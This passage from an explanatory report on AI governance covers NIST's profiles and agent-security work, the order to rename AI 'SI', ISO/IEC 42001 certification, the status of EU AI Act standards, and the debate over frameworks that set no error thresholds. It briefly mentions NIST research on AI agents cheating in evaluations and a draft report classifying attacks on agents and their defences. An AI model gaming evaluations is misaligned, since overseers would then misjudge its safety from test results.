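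NIST is also adapting the framework to particular uses in documents called profiles. It published one for generative AI in July 2024. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced another in April, for operators of critical infrastructure. This profile will cover deterministic behaviour (the same input always produces the same output), explainability, fail-safe operation and resistance to attack, and will help operators state their requirements to developers and suppliers. One example in the announcement is a system that loses performance gradually under bad conditions and alerts its human supervisors. The announcement is an outline and contains no thresholds, though they would fit more naturally in a profile for one sector than in a framework for everybody.

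AI agents are harder to fit into the framework because they use other software and can act in ways that nobody listed beforehand. NIST received about 400 responses to its request for advice on securing agents, and has published research on how agents try to cheat in evaluations. As of March, it had not yet published its guidelines on agent security. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft report that classifies attacks on agents and possible defences, with comments open until 18 December. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), based on a May meeting of more than 400 people, covers what to do when something goes wrong. It lists clarifying the responsibilities of a system's developers, deployers and users among the tasks for future work. An office that deploys an agent today can therefore get NIST's help in describing the risks, but will have to divide the responsibilities in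 its own contracts.

### Why NIST now writes "SI"

The titles of these newer documents follow the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the administration, as quoted in Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (2026), the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

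Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order renames AI "superintelligence" but keeps the existing statutory definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means an intellect beyond human abilities, but in a federal document it could refer to a program that scores benefit applications. The order does not apply to statutes, and Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now.

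Government agencies use the old and new terms inconsistently. Giella found both on the websites of several federal departments, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "AI". NIST's framework pages still use the old term, but its list of characteristics uses the new one, so anyone looking for its guidance should search for both.

### Certificates and European standards

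An organisation that wants outside confirmation can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections an organisation uses to control its use of AI. NIST's framework covers many of the same topics, but organisations cannot be certified under it.

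A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that an auditor found the required management system in place, but not that the organisation's decisions are good, because the standard sets no maximum error rate. The benefits office could earn one even with seven in ten of its flags wrong, if it had assessed this risk, assigned somebody to deal with it and reviewed the results. A certificate is still useful to an outsider, because an office without such a system would probably not know how many of its flags were wrong.

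The European standards will carry more legal weight. The EU's AI Act makes its requirements for high-risk systems compulsory, though it has postponed them until at least December 2027, and companies will be able to use the standards to show that they comply. The European Commission must first approve each standard for this purpose. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives their status on 10 July 2026:

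| Subject | Stage |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Approved by member states, with publication expected that summer |
| Risk management, cybersecurity, logging, terminology | In public consultation |
| Computer vision | Consultation finished, with a further vote to come |
| Bias, data quality | With the Commission, with public consultation expected in September |

The standard closest to completion concerns how a company organises its work, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. The standards on bias and data quality, which bear more directly on whom a system wrongly flags, were further behind. The Act does not supply the missing thresholds either. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and a remaining risk that the maker judges acceptable, so European organisations will also have to choose most thresholds themselves.

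### Whether a framework without thresholds is enough

A bad system can satisfy NIST's framework. The benefits office could record a high tolerance for errors, measure the system accurately, find that it stays within that tolerance and deploy it. About half of the framework's 72 outcomes call for documentation, and it is easier to write a document than to act on it, as Robodebt's unheeded legal advice showed.

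NIST's defence is that the right thresholds depend on context, which is correct but incomplete. Missing one case in five may be tolerable in a search for overpaid benefits but not in an aircraft's collision warning. A federal agency that set the same thresholds for hospitals, banks and music services would get most of them wrong.

But the defence shows only that NIST should not choose the thresholds. It doesn't justify letting an organisation choose them in private or after the test. NIST could keep the framework neutral between uses and still ask every organisation to fix its thresholds in advance, publish them, and explain any decision to go ahead with a system that misses them. An office could still set a low standard, but applicants, journalists and the city council could see it.

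The criticism that NIST's framework leads to compliance on paper is also only partly fair. Amsterdam's extensive documentation of Smart Check helped the city recognise that the pilot had failed. Unlike in Robodebt, the people who read the results were able and willing to stop the project. NIST asks organisations to give someone that power, but its framework is voluntary and cannot compel anyone to use it.

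Disputes over words do less damage if the measurements stay the same. "Objectivity" became "fairness", "AI" became "SI", and the revised framework will drop other terms, but the false positive rate in the north of the city is 16.5% whichever terms are used. The greater risk is that an office will stop collecting the figures because the word for them has fallen out of favour.

It is unknown whether organisations that adopt the framework make better decisions. No published study appears to have compared their error rates, or the harm they cause, with those of similar organisations that have not. A simple comparison would probably make the framework look more effective than it is, since organisations that volunteer for it are likely to be more careful already. A better test would have a few dozen benefits offices adopt it in random order, while outside investigators checked the same number of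 randomly chosen decisions at each office every year.
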